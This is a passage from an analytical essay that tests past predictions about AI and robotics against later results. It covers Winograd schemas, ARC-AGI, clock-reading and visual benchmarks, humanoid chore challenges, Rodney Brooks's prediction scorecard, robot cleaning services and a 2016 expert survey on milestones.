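The flawed sentences can't explain much of the result. Even if the 90.1% model got all 37 of them right, it must also have got about 89% of the other 236 right. Another group built WinoGrande, a collection of some 44,000 problems with a filter meant to remove this kind of shortcut, and models reached near-human scores on that too. Kocijan and colleagues object that many of WinoGrande's sentences are poorly made. They also acknowledge that Elazar's analysis covered models trained on the task and doesn't apply to later models that succeeded without such training.

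Kocijan and colleagues suggested harder tests of common sense, such as giving free-form answers about a long document or carrying out a new task from spoken or written instructions. Millions of people now use language models for both. The models still make odd mistakes, but in hindsight the jump in 2019 looks more like an early sign of a broad ability than a trick with pronouns.

### The object on the table

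LeCun proposed a one-question test in a January 2022 interview with Lex Fridman. If someone puts an object on a table and pushes the table, the object moves too. LeCun believed that no text in the world explains this, so a model trained only on text would never learn it, even one as powerful as an imagined "GPT-5000."

Within about a year, people were putting the question to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model trained on text, and it answered that the object would move with the table. OpenAI gave September 2021 as the cutoff for the model's training data, so the interview was almost certainly not in it. A model can learn the rule from enough sentences about drinks that spill when someone bumps a table or luggage that travels with a train, even if LeCun was right that nobody bothers to write the rule itself down.

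One correct answer refutes this claim, because LeCun named a specific fact and said "never", though it doesn't show a general grasp of physics. Correct answers in text don't settle whether his broader theory, that AI needs a world model, is right, because he is now concerned with planning and acting. In April 2026, according to Brown University (2026), he defined such a model as a system that predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an imagined action. But he had presented the table as a clear case of what text could not teach, so it would be reasonable to trust the theory somewhat less after it failed in that case.

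### Coloured grids and games without instructions

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, published the most influential of these tests, now called ARC-AGI, in November 2019. In each puzzle the solver sees a few pairs of small grids made of coloured squares. For example, the first grid in every pair might contain a closed green outline among scattered dots, and the second might be the same grid with the outline filled in yellow. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every square right. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers doesn't help much.

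Chollet argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce that skill with enough practice data, as with chess. He wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns something new, so his puzzles rely only on things that young children know, such as what counts as an object, how to count, and simple geometry. He used the puzzles' ease for people as a check that a solver needs no specialist knowledge, and did not assume that machines master easy tasks first.

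| Version | How people did | Early AI scores | Later AI scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-1, November 2019 | 64% on average on the public evaluation puzzles | 20% for the winner of a 2020 contest; 5% for GPT-4o in 2024 | 75.7% for a preview of OpenAI's o3 in December 2024; 87.5% with 172 times the computing |
| ARC-AGI-2, March 2025 | At least two people solved every puzzle within two attempts | About 3% for the released o3 in spring 2025 | 54.2% for GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 |
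| ARC-AGI-3, March 2026 | People can solve every game | 0.43% for GPT-5.5 in spring 2026 | 62.7% or 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra later in 2026, depending on the set-up |

Nearly every puzzle in the first version was solved by at least one person, but the average person missed about a third of the harder public ones. The o3 preview therefore probably outscored the average person by the end of 2024, although it was tested on a different set of puzzles. Its higher score cost thousands of dollars per puzzle.

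By spring 2026 the best models did so well on the second version of ARC-AGI that the blogger ddxgz called it "almost saturated" in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. The third version had just replaced it. It consists of 135 small games without instructions, so a player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The blogger expected low scores on it but was surprised by how low they were. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%.

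That gap closed within months. In late July, Jens Lehmann, Andrei Aioanei and Sahar Vahdati reported 100% on the public games for $2,986, according to the *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test. Developers can study the public games in advance, which weakens this evidence. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, also from ARC Prize, gives the results on games the foundation withholds.

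GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when the software around it also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. With that reasoning preserved, it scored 96.7% even at the lowest effort setting. A good part of the model's apparent limit therefore came from how much it could remember between moves. But scores had also risen from under 1% when models could keep only their notes.

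ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, to see how many actions people need to finish the games. It expected that machines able to finish the games would still need more actions than people. Astra, with its reasoning preserved, used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

People are still much cheaper. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, which would be about $140 per game if it had played all 135. It played only some of them, so the actual cost per game was higher. The cost matters to Chollet's original question about efficiency. It matters less to the question of whether a machine can do the task at all, and the price of a given result in AI usually falls.

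### Clocks, letters and overlapping circles

Progress on simple visual tasks has been slower. In 2025, Alek Safar built ClockBench from 180 new clock faces, some with Roman numerals or mirrored layouts, and tested 11 models and five people on it. The people read 89.1% of the clocks correctly, and the best model read 13.3% (The Decoder, *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*). Alibaba's Qwen3-VL leads a later leaderboard with 39.4% (ClockBench, *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*). By April 2026, GPT-5.4 had the best score, 50.6%, compared with 90.1% for people (Agarwal, 2026, *AI models can correctly read analogue clocks only 50% of time*).

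Those models are no longer the newest, so the gap may have narrowed since. There is also reason to think that no fundamental obstacle keeps models from reading clocks. On a separate set of clocks in *State Beyond Appearance* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got within a minute of the right time on 22% of them. A version of Qwen3-VL small enough to run on a laptop scored 16.8%, and special training raised that to 67.2%. A big company could presumably do the same with a big model if it wanted to.

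Image generators also have trouble drawing clocks. They tend to set the hands at ten past ten, a pattern learned from watch advertisements. *It's Always 10:10* (2026) found that rewording the request reduces this bias only slightly, but giving the generator a reference picture overcomes it.

Letter counting became a popular joke in 2024, when users noticed that leading chatbots found two r's in "strawberry". The chatbots made this mistake because language models receive text in chunks called tokens, which are often several letters long and don't directly show how a word is spelled. A model can get around this by spelling the word out first. By September 2024, OpenAI's o1, which worked through problems step by step before answering, could usually do so.

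The strawberry question soon became useless as a test because everyone, including the developers, knew about it. Fresh questions are more informative. In October 2025, students on an AI course in Lausanne each wrote five questions that looked easy for people but leading chatbots got wrong, including some that involved manipulating the letters in a string. Santelmo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Blind-Spots-Bench*, cleaned these up into 235 problems and gave them to newer models. GPT-5.5 answered about 84% of the text questions correctly, and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 83%.

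Some of that improvement comes from how the questions were chosen. A student who tries questions until a chatbot makes a mistake will collect some that the chatbot usually gets right, so the same model would do better the second time. But Santelmo and colleagues also found large gains between successive versions of the same models on the same questions, which are harder to explain this way. Questions about pictures remained more difficult. The best model got 67% of them right, and no model got more than 60% of those that required counting objects.

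Models were already weak at counting in July 2024, when Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues tested four leading ones on seven tasks resembling an eye exam (*Vision language models are blind*). The tasks included saying whether two circles overlap, counting how many times two lines cross, and identifying which letter in a word has a red ring around it. The models averaged 58%, against 24% for guessing, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with 78%. The researchers expected people to score 100%.

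"Blind" was too strong a word, because the models did almost perfectly when the shapes were further apart. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues also looked inside two small open models and found that the part that processes images held enough information to solve two of the tasks with more than 99% accuracy, but the part that produces language failed to turn that information into the right answer. Willison argued at the time that failures like these are worth knowing about but don't justify sweeping statements, just as trouble with counting letters doesn't make language models useless.

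Extra thinking time didn't help much with circles or clocks. The two models in the 2024 study that reasoned at length before answering were no better than the others, and on the ClockBench leaderboard GPT-5 Pro scored 11.1% while the faster GPT-5 Chat scored 32.8%. If a model misreads the position of a clock hand, reasoning carefully from the wrong position won't produce the right time. This may partly explain why visual tests have stayed hard for models longer than text puzzles, on which step-by-step reasoning brought quick gains.

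Scores on the 2024 tasks have become hard to compare because recent results are mostly for small models. In April 2026, the top score listed in Wizwand's *Visual Reasoning on VLMsAreBlind* was 61.9%, from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL.

A newer test suggests that the underlying weakness remained in August 2026. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored between 60% and 90% on five older collections of misleading pictures, several of which check whether a model reports what an image shows or what such images usually show. It scored 22.3% on 600 newly generated pictures in *SABRE* (2026). The comparison exaggerates the drop, since most of the older collections use yes-or-no questions, half of which a model can get right by guessing, and the researchers designed the new pictures to expose blind spots. Even so, a model that had truly solved the older tests should have done better.

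### Replacing a beaten test

Among the tests that models have beaten, each lasted less time than the one before. Winograd schemas lasted eight years after Levesque published them, the first ARC-AGI about five, the second roughly a year, and the third less than nine months. This is partly because researchers launched the later tests when models were already strong and companies were eager to report scores on them. The trend doesn't hold for clock reading or simple geometry.

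However, a low score was a poor guide to how long a test would stay hard for AI. Scores on the schemas stayed near chance for seven years and then rose to 90% in less than two, and scores on the third ARC-AGI rose from below 1% to 62.7% within one year. As with image recognition before 2012, the earlier scores did not show that a jump was close.

Success on one version of ARC-AGI has only partly carried over to the next. Models that had nearly mastered one version started close to zero on its successor. The designers of each new version looked for tasks that current models couldn't do, so low initial scores were almost guaranteed. Scores that stayed at zero would be a bigger problem for people who believe in rapid progress, but so far scores have risen.

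AI enthusiasts often complain that as soon as a machine does something, sceptics stop counting it as intelligence. Yudkowsky thinks this complaint overlooks that people are unsure how much thought a task requires, so the first impressive tasks machines manage will tend to be those whose difficulty people most overestimated. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, observers learned something about progress in AI, but they also learned that a computer could play chess without much general ability. Yudkowsky drew a different lesson from AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, because its methods were more general.

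Replacing a beaten test can be reasonable, especially when someone objected to the test before it was beaten, since that objection can't be an excuse invented afterward. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter emailed Davis in February 2011 to warn that the schemas would inspire "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and no understanding. That April another researcher, Ed Hovy, guessed that a smart graduate student could crack them, and Kocijan later did so as a graduate student. When ARC Prize launched the third version of its test, it said that a perfect score would not prove that AGI had arrived.

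It is less reasonable to replace the test without revising the forecast. If the failures of 2016 were a reason to think human-level AI was distant, the successes of 2019 should have made it seem closer.

A sceptic can reply that the models solved the schemas without common sense. Kocijan and colleagues roughly agree, and say it was a mistake to assume that a machine must do a task the way people do. But this reply weakens the argument as a source of reassurance. If a program can resolve pronouns without common sense, it might also find software flaws or write persuasive messages without it, in which case its lack of common sense protects no one from either.

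After o3's result in December 2024, Chollet proposed a rule for when to stop replacing the puzzles. He wrote that people will know AGI is here once they can no longer create tasks that are easy for ordinary humans and hard for AI. This is a fair definition because he announced it in advance and it could in principle prove him wrong. It would be a poor warning of dangerous capabilities, though, because failing a single easy task, such as reading a mirrored clock, would be enough to keep AI from meeting it.

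## What became of claims about hands and housework?

In 2010 a robot at the University of California, Berkeley, folded towels it had never seen before. Jeremy Maitin-Shepard, Pieter Abbeel and colleagues gave it towels of different sizes. The robot lifted each towel, turned it in front of its cameras to look for corners, took hold of two of them, and laid the towel on a table to fold. It folded all 50 towels in the main test, taking an average of 1,478 seconds, or nearly 25 minutes, for each. The video that made the robot famous was sped up 50 times.

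Towels are hard for robots because a crumpled towel can take countless shapes, so a robot can't match what it sees to a stored picture. In 2009 someone could still say that no robot could fold an unfamiliar towel, but that was wrong within a year. It remained true for much longer that no robot could usefully do the laundry, because robots were much slower than a person, who folds a towel in a few seconds.

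Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, chose a harder chore in 2007, when he said that people would never see a robot make a cup of coffee. He meant a robot that could walk into an unfamiliar house, find the kitchen, recognise the coffee machine and work out how to use it. He thought that nobody could program such a robot and that it would have to learn, partly by watching people. AI researchers later proposed this task as a test of human-level AI, called the coffee test.

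No robot seems to have passed Wozniak's coffee test. In January 2024 a Californian start-up filmed a humanoid putting a pod into a coffee machine and starting it, but the machine was already in front of the robot, and finding the machine is a large part of the test. Jonathan Roberts, a robotics professor at Queensland University of Technology, wrote in 2026 that a humanoid making tea in the customer's own kitchen was still science fiction. But Wozniak was right about the method, because robots now learn chores by copying people. In late 2025 this worked much better than at least one specialist had expected.

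### Fifteen chores

Benjie Holson, a roboticist at the warehouse-robot company Robust.AI, thinks people mainly want robots to do chores, and he was disappointed when a 2025 competition for humanoid robots featured kickboxing. That September he filmed himself doing 15 everyday tasks in a silver bodysuit and offered medals to the first robots to match him. Under the rules in his *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, a robot had to work by itself, be shown in uncut video at normal speed, and take no more than ten times as long as he had. It also had to be a general-purpose machine, so an industrial orange peeler didn't qualify.

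Holson had noticed that one method was behind the impressive videos of the time. A person steers a robot through a task of 10 to 30 seconds, hundreds of times, and a neural network learns to imitate the recordings. He listed four limits of this method, and noted that each had exceptions:

- The operator gets no force feedback from the robot's wrists, so can't feel how hard it is pushing or twisting. A robot that copies the operator can't do better.
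- The operator can do little with the robot's fingers except open and close them.
- The robot has no sense of touch.
- The robot's movements are accurate only to about 1–3 cm, by Holson's estimate from videos.

Folding a towel avoids all four obstacles. Pinching and pulling are enough, a camera can show whether the grip is good, and an error of a centimetre or so doesn't matter. Holson therefore thought people were wrong to infer from laundry videos that the same robots might soon do anything. He picked chores that seemed to need more than this, such as turning a key or peeling an orange. He made this shared-obstacle reasoning unusually easy to check by naming both the obstacles and the tasks.

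He expected a robot to get through a door with a round knob by December 2025. He thought hanging up a dress shirt was 3 to 10 years away, because buttons are difficult and a strong, nimble robot hand is too big for a sleeve. In a later interview, Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, he recalled expecting robots to manage some of the easiest tasks within a month or two, more over the next six months, and the hardest after a year or a year and a half.

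By mid-October, IHMC Robotics had won the first medal with a robot that went through the round-knob door in 18 seconds. On 22 December, about three months after Holson issued the challenge, Physical Intelligence published videos of its robots doing most of the remaining tasks. The table shows the status of the 15 tasks when Holson released his next list.

| Event | Done | Not done as Holson set it |
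| --- | --- | --- |
| Doors | Push open a round-knob door; pull open a self-closing door and go through | Push through a self-closing door |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt; turn a sock inside out | Hang a dress shirt and fasten a button |
| Tools | Clean a window with spray and paper towels; make a peanut butter sandwich | Use a key dropped into the hand |
| Fingertips | Roll up matched socks; use a dog-waste bag | Peel an orange without a tool |
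| Wet work | Wipe a counter; clean peanut butter off the robot's own hand; wash a greasy pan | None |

Scientific American credits Physical Intelligence with 11 of the 15 tasks. In its own account, the company counted ten successes, including an easier version of the key task. It also peeled an orange with a metal tool but didn't count that as a success, so the orange is probably the eleventh. Another company, Sunday Robotics, rolled the socks.

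### How the robots learned

Physical Intelligence used a vision-language-action model, which is a neural network that takes camera images and instructions and outputs robot movements. The training went roughly as follows:

1. The company started with a network that had already learned from text and images. Such a network has some idea of what a teapot is, and that someone might want to fill it with water.
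2. It trained the network on a large and varied collection of robot data, from which the network picked up basic skills such as holding and wiping. The result was a general model called π0.6.
3. For each of Holson's chores, people steered a robot through the task again and again while a computer recorded the camera images and the movements.
4. The company then fine-tuned the model, which means adjusting it further on the new recordings so that its movements matched the operators'.
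5. The robot attempted the chore with nobody steering.

Most chores required under nine hours of recordings. Turning a sock inside out required about eight, and the shape of the gripper made the task awkward.

On average, the robots completed a task 52% of the time, and their average progress through a task was 72%. A robot that makes a sandwich but fails to cut it gets substantial credit for progress but isn't counted as completing the task. Physical Intelligence says the robots' behaviour was often inconsistent and that it hadn't done everything it could to make them reliable.

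The company also fine-tuned an ordinary vision-language model that had skipped the second step. It never completed a task and averaged 9% progress. The nine hours were thus the last part of a much larger course of training, and they were enough mostly because of the earlier training. The company thinks a shortage of such data is the main reason physical skills have lagged. LeCun's ten-year-old has also spent years handling plates before learning to load a dishwasher, but still needs far less practice on the task itself.

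Holson told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what simple grippers and cameras could do. He had thought that inserting a key and spreading peanut butter would require measuring force, but when he visited Physical Intelligence he learned that its robots had no force sensors. A camera on the wrist, close to the fingers, shows the rubber on the fingertips deforming and the knife pressing into the bread. The model can estimate from these images how hard the robot is pushing.

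Robots did most of the tasks even though the obstacles that the tasks were supposed to reveal remained. Holson's four limits were real, but he was wrong about which chores they ruled out. Something similar had happened with Winograd schemas, except that Holson was an expert who had set his test only three months earlier.

### What the medals are worth

Physical Intelligence followed several of Holson's rules only loosely. It used fixed robots for some tasks, although he had asked for mobile ones, and argued that a moving base wouldn't have made those tasks harder. Holson had dropped a keyring into his palm and found the right key without putting it down. The company's robot picked the key up from a table, which skips much of the difficult finger work. The company didn't attempt the dress shirt because its gripper was too wide for the sleeve, one of the two problems Holson had predicted.

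Some of Holson's readers also complained that robots were waving a sponge around more than cleaning, which is a fair criticism of a contest judged by video. One good video was enough to win a medal, so the results are only demonstrations.

Holson was trying to guess which abilities robots would gain next, so he left out chores that looked hopeless. The results show that he misjudged how fast robots would progress on tasks just beyond their abilities, but they are weaker evidence about housework in general.

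He used to think home robots were at least 15 years away, but in the interview, published in the magazine's July 2026 issue, he said at least six. He had expected even a useful demonstration in a human space to take much longer than it did. He didn't shorten his estimate further because a robot that works on one table may fail on another, or under different lights or with a different sock. He said each step towards generality takes about ten times as much data, so collecting it takes weeks or months instead of days. He compared this with the long wait for Waymo's rides.

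Holson then published a harder list of 15 tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*. They include catching a thrown egg, separating a yolk using the shell, hammering in a nail, throwing a yo-yo, putting a cover on a duvet, sorting a hand of cards without showing it, and getting into a car and fastening the seat belt. Several require quick reactions, which none of the first 15 did. To address the complaint about sponges, he included cleaning up a ketchup spill without leaving residue. He gave no dates this time and said he was less confident in his guesses than before.

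At least two companies have since reported progress. According to GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026), the Chinese company Xingdong Era said in April that its robot had peeled an orange without a tool. It also said its robots had beaten Physical Intelligence's times by 25% on the key task and 30% on the sock task. If Holson accepts the orange result, the dress shirt becomes the only gold-medal task that no robot has done in any form.

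Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy* shows two humanoids tidying a bedroom together and making the bed in under two minutes. That is close to the easiest bedroom task on the second list, for which Holson requires two sheets, a comforter and decorative pillows. The companies reported both results themselves and gave no success rate for either.

### Does dexterity need touch?

Rodney Brooks, who in 2014 thought malevolent AI was centuries off, works closely with Holson at Robust.AI. His September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, argues that humanoid robots will not learn by current methods to do chores like Holson's, which he says any eight-year-old can do. He calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to match people at manual work within decades.

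Brooks's argument starts from the three great successes of learning from large amounts of data: speech recognition, image labelling and language models. In each case, he says, engineers first put the data into a form that suited the problem. Speech systems cut sound into short frames and split it into frequency bands, using techniques that grew out of telephone engineering. Image networks have a built-in structure that lets them recognise a cat anywhere in a picture. Language models receive text already divided into tokens. The engineers were building on long experience of recording and transmitting speech, pictures and writing.

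There is no standard way to record what a hand feels, store it and play it back to someone else. Yet a human hand has about 17,000 pressure receptors in its hairless skin, with around 1,000 at each fingertip. Brooks concludes that companies training robots on video are collecting the wrong data. He also suspects they are teaching the wrong thing, because a robot typically learns which movement should follow from its current sensor readings, while a person seems to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

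His most vivid evidence comes from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. A woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she repeatedly fails to pick up a match, fumbles with the one she finally gets, and takes four times as long.

The experiment supports Brooks's point that dexterity depends heavily on touch, but the woman still lit the match. Holson allowed robots ten times as long as he took himself, so she would have passed easily under his rules. The experiment suggests that losing touch makes a person slow and clumsy, but it doesn't show that the task becomes impossible, especially since she could still see, feel with the rest of her hand and sense the forces in her muscles.

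In the podcast interview *Ken Goldberg on why your robot butler isn't here yet*, Goldberg, a robotics professor at Berkeley, asks listeners to imagine pushing a pencil across a table with one finger. It soon swivels away, in a direction that depends on microscopic contacts underneath it. He says no model could predict the pencil's path exactly. People can grasp the pencil without predicting its path because they put their fingers around it, so that it has nowhere to go, before closing them.

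If objects are this unpredictable, a robot has to correct itself as it goes or grasp things in a way that tolerates mistakes. Touch is good for guiding corrections, but a close camera can guide some of them too, which is probably why Physical Intelligence's robots did so well without touch. A camera helps less when the hand hides the object, as when somebody feels for keys in a pocket.

Brooks's stronger claims are about robots that do paid work, and the December results don't refute those. Using his rule of thumb, he estimated that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Some builders seem to agree with him about touch. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, reports that 1X has given its home robot, NEO, hands that sense touch and control force. Brooks has a commercial interest, because his company sells wheeled robots and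 investors have asked him why they should bother when humanoids are coming.

### Brooks's scorecard

Few skeptics of robot hype have made predictions as easy to check as Brooks's. On 1 January 2018 he published predictions with dates attached and promised to review them every year until 2050. The table lists his predictions about robots in homes and around people, with his verdicts from *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) and from a further review in mid-2026, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

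| What a robot would do | Earliest date Brooks gave | His verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Get around almost any US home, with its steps and clutter | Lab demonstration 2026; expensive product 2030; affordable product 2035 | No demonstration by mid-2026, so the product dates may be too early |
| Help old people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | 2028 | Correct, called 18 months ahead; no reliable demonstration of even one task |
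| Carry a package from a vehicle to inside the front door | Lab demonstration 2025; in use 2028 | Correct on use, called 18 months ahead; no plausible demonstration |
| Have dexterous hands that anyone can buy | 2030, and by 2040 at the latest | Open; good progress only in suction grippers |
| Seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | 2048 | Open |

None of these things has come early, so Brooks's record on robots is good. He says he was slightly too optimistic overall, although readers in 2018 took him for a pessimist. Optimists about home robots have a much worse record over the same period.

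But the format makes it easy for Brooks to score well. Nearly all the robot predictions say that something will happen no earlier than a certain year, so they count as correct however late the robot is. Someone who had written 2100 in every row would have the same score. The only robot prediction in the table with a latest date is the one about hands, and he added "I hope!" to it.

Brooks also judges his own predictions. In mid-2026 he dismissed many humanoid videos because the "homes" in them were film sets with wide, clear walkways. In September 2026 Figure tested its robots in 30 unfamiliar homes, which answers part of that complaint. It is unclear whether the robots dealt with steps, as Brooks's prediction requires. Even if the test counted as the lab demonstration he predicted, it would fit his forecast of no earlier than 2026.

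His newer prediction will be harder to score. He expects deployable dexterity to "remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036", but says it may still improve markedly. A robot that reliably cleans kitchens in 2035 with two clumsy fingers could fit both statements, so people would learn little from the prediction's accuracy about whether to buy such a robot or worry about it.

Brooks's success in predicting the progress of robots also didn't extend to language. In the 2025 essay he writes that the fluency of language models was beyond what anyone expected to see soon, and that they achieved it with "none of the long expected grounding in experience in the real world". In 2014 he had treated a machine's lack of understanding as a reason for calm. He has been right that machines would be slow to cope with staircases and bathtubs, but this did not help him foresee which abilities they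 would gain without first mastering such physical tasks.

### Robots in customers' homes

By late 2026 people in San Francisco could pay for a humanoid robot to clean their apartments. The first American service, Gatsby, began on 14 May and charges $150 a clean, as Hart (2026) reports in *Robot Cleaning Service Gatsby Launches at $150 Per Clean*. Gatsby is a booking service for other companies' robots. Hart puts its price at the low end of what human cleaners charge.

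A second company, Tau Robotics, announced its $30-an-hour service at the end of July. In ABC News' *San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots* (2026), Tau's chief executive, Alex Koch, said that current AI can't fully control a humanoid. A person steers each robot from a central location, with some help from AI. Koch said that vacuuming was going "pretty well already" and that wiping a kitchen counter was "pretty doable". The robots can also take out the trash, according to Broderick's *A startup in California is renting out humanoid robots* (2026).

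Goldberg told ABC News he would be very surprised if the robots did anything close to a useful job of cleaning a house, since even picking objects up off the floor is still a challenge. He also warned that someone may have sped up a video, steered the robot or arranged the room. One of Tau's videos, of a robot getting out of a minivan, was sped up.

In December the service was still a pilot for selected applicants. Tau usually sends two robots to a home (Maxam, 2026, *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning*), so a typical visit keeps two operators busy. Tau is weak evidence of what AI can do, because most of the skill still seems to come from the remote operators. The recordings could help train a later robot to work alone, much as Physical Intelligence's demonstrations did.

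1X offers its NEO robot for $20,000, or $499 a month, and planned to have it in American homes by the end of 2026. Mielnik writes in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (2026) that remote operators would steer it at first because it can't yet work entirely by itself, which raises obvious privacy questions. In October, Компьютерра reported in *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) that NEO was on sale and that the operator wore a virtual-reality headset. Brooks had written in January that every current plan for humanoids in customers' homes involved a remote operator, and that was still true for at least Tau and NEO.

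The best numbers for robots working alone come from Figure's September test. Hart reports that Figure's robots completed 56% of their tasks across the 30 homes, compared with 9% for an experimental baseline. They succeeded 67% of the time at making beds and 62% at folding towels, but only 40% at tidying away toys, which come in many shapes and may be anywhere in the room.

Success rates alone don't show most of the progress in towel folding. The Berkeley robot of 2010 had a perfect score, but it worked in a laboratory, did nothing else and took 25 minutes. Figure's robot scored lower, but it had to fold towels in strangers' homes, and the same system also made beds and picked up toys.

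Even so, a robot with a 60% success rate needs someone to watch it, because it will probably fail at least one of several chores. If it has a 60% chance of completing each of five chores, and failing at one doesn't affect the others, it will finish all five only about 8% of the time. At 99% per chore, it would finish all five about 95% of the time. This is why Holson expects several more years of work.

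Humanoids also remain rare. Hart cites an estimate of roughly 7,000 in industrial and professional use in 2025, when companies shipped tens of millions of robot vacuum cleaners. These successors to the Roomba that Brooks described in 2014 still do most of the world's automated housework.

### A sprint and a dishwasher

The competition that annoyed Holson took place again in Beijing in August 2026, with more than 2,000 robots. On 26 August a humanoid called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, according to AP's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again* (2026). Usain Bolt's world record is 9.58 seconds. The same model had won the race a year earlier in 21.5 seconds.

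The winner and several others then crashed into a padded barrier. Some of the robots gave off sparks, staff sprayed them with fire extinguishers, and almost all the runners eventually left on stretchers. Running fast in a straight line on a clear track is a hard engineering problem, but the task doesn't vary. Jonathan Hurst of Oregon State University told AP that the real measure would be humanoids working by themselves for hours in warehouses and factories.

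The Games also included housework, hotel service, bricklaying, book sorting and picking up beans with tweezers, but these events got much less attention. AP gives the sprint times to a hundredth of a second but mentions housework without a result. Roberts thinks the practical events were the true test, and writes that they exposed the problems that sport leaves out, such as a cable lying at the wrong angle, an object slightly out of reach, or a package shifting in the robot's grip. The robot then has to notice the problem and recover without human help.

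Roberts uses the dishwasher to explain why housework is difficult for robots. The robot has to see each item under whatever light the kitchen has, work out how to pick it up and how hard to grip, find a place for it, and respond if a plate slips. Each step is hard, and the robot must get the whole sequence right every time. He thinks sending people to the Moon is more straightforward than building a humanoid that can reliably load and unload a dishwasher.

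When Yudkowsky asked what AI would not manage within two years, the other task a panellist named was unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything. That prediction was right. If "manage" means doing the task reliably in an ordinary kitchen, as Roberts has in mind, it would still have been right with a horizon of nine years. LeCun's dishwasher example has also held up well by that standard.

AI researchers have made forecasts about both running and laundry, but ordinary intuition would have been badly wrong about whether robots would manage fast running or housework first. A robot ran 100 metres in under nine and a half seconds, faster than any human has, before a robot unloaded a dishwasher, which nearly anyone can do.

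## Did AI researchers predict the right order?

Even if ordinary intuition ranks tasks badly, AI researchers might be able to predict which ones machines will learn first. The ordering version of the argument could then still work, as long as an expert supplies the order. A 2016 survey is a good place to check because it includes forecasts for housework, sport, school essays and advanced mathematics.

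*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier et al., 2017) surveyed 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, of whom 352 replied. Each person received four milestones, chosen at random from a list of 32. The milestones included playing games such as poker and Angry Birds, writing a bestselling novel, and producing a song that experienced listeners couldn't tell from a new one by Taylor Swift.

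The researchers had to say when each task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-funded labs could do it within a year if it chose to. This definition separates what AI can do from what companies care about. It also makes the forecasts hard to score, since outsiders rarely know whether a lab could have done a task it didn't try.

The table gives the median forecasts for six of the tasks, from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016).

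| Milestone | What a machine has to do | Years to a 50% chance | Outcome by December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laundry | Fold it as well and as fast as a typical clothing-store employee | 5.5 | Apparently not done |
| Essay | Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades and passes plagiarism detectors | 7 | Done in 2023 |
| Race | Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets, on two legs | 10 | Done in effect in April 2026 |
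| LEGO | Assemble any set from its instructions, with general-purpose robot hardware | 10 | Apparently not done |
| Putnam | Match the best entrants in a very hard mathematics contest for undergraduates | 35 | Done in December 2025 |
| Theorems | Routinely and autonomously prove theorems fit for top journals, and think of them too | 50 | Proofs in 2026; the rest is debatable |

### How AI did the mathematics

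The Putnam competition has 12 problems worth ten points each and lasts six hours. In December 2025 the median entrant scored 2 points and the best scored 110, according to the MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2026). The start-up Axiom gave the same problems to AxiomProver, its program for writing proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. AxiomProver solved all 12, according to *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (Axiom, 2026).

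AI finished only eight of those solutions within the exam time, so the best students would have won under exam conditions. But the survey's wording sets no time limit, and 12 correct proofs score more than 110 points. By that reading, AI reached the milestone nine and a half years after the survey rather than the predicted 35.

Axiom also found that its program and its mathematicians had trouble with different problems, so even within a single exam, difficulty for people was an unreliable guide to difficulty for the program. An argument that people can write in a couple of paragraphs took the program 518 minutes and 2,054 lines. Practically everyone at the company could not solve another problem, but the program solved it in five hours.

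Theorems came soon afterwards, as Williams (2026) describes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. In May 2026 a language model from OpenAI settled a fairly well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which carries a million-dollar prize, and in October it released 706 significant results at once. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859.

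These results are well beyond what most papers in top journals achieve, and 706 at once surely counts as routine. But the milestone also requires the machine to work autonomously and generate the theorems itself, and people posed the most famous of these problems long ago, so a strict reader could still call the milestone unmet. Either way, the proofs came about 40 years before the researchers' median date.

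### How robots did

The Associated Press' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026) reports that a robot made by Honor, a smartphone company, navigated the 21 km course by itself and finished in 50 minutes and 26 seconds in April 2026. At that pace it would cover 5 km in about 12 minutes, faster than any human has. This shows that the ten-year forecast was very good, even without a test of the exact race.

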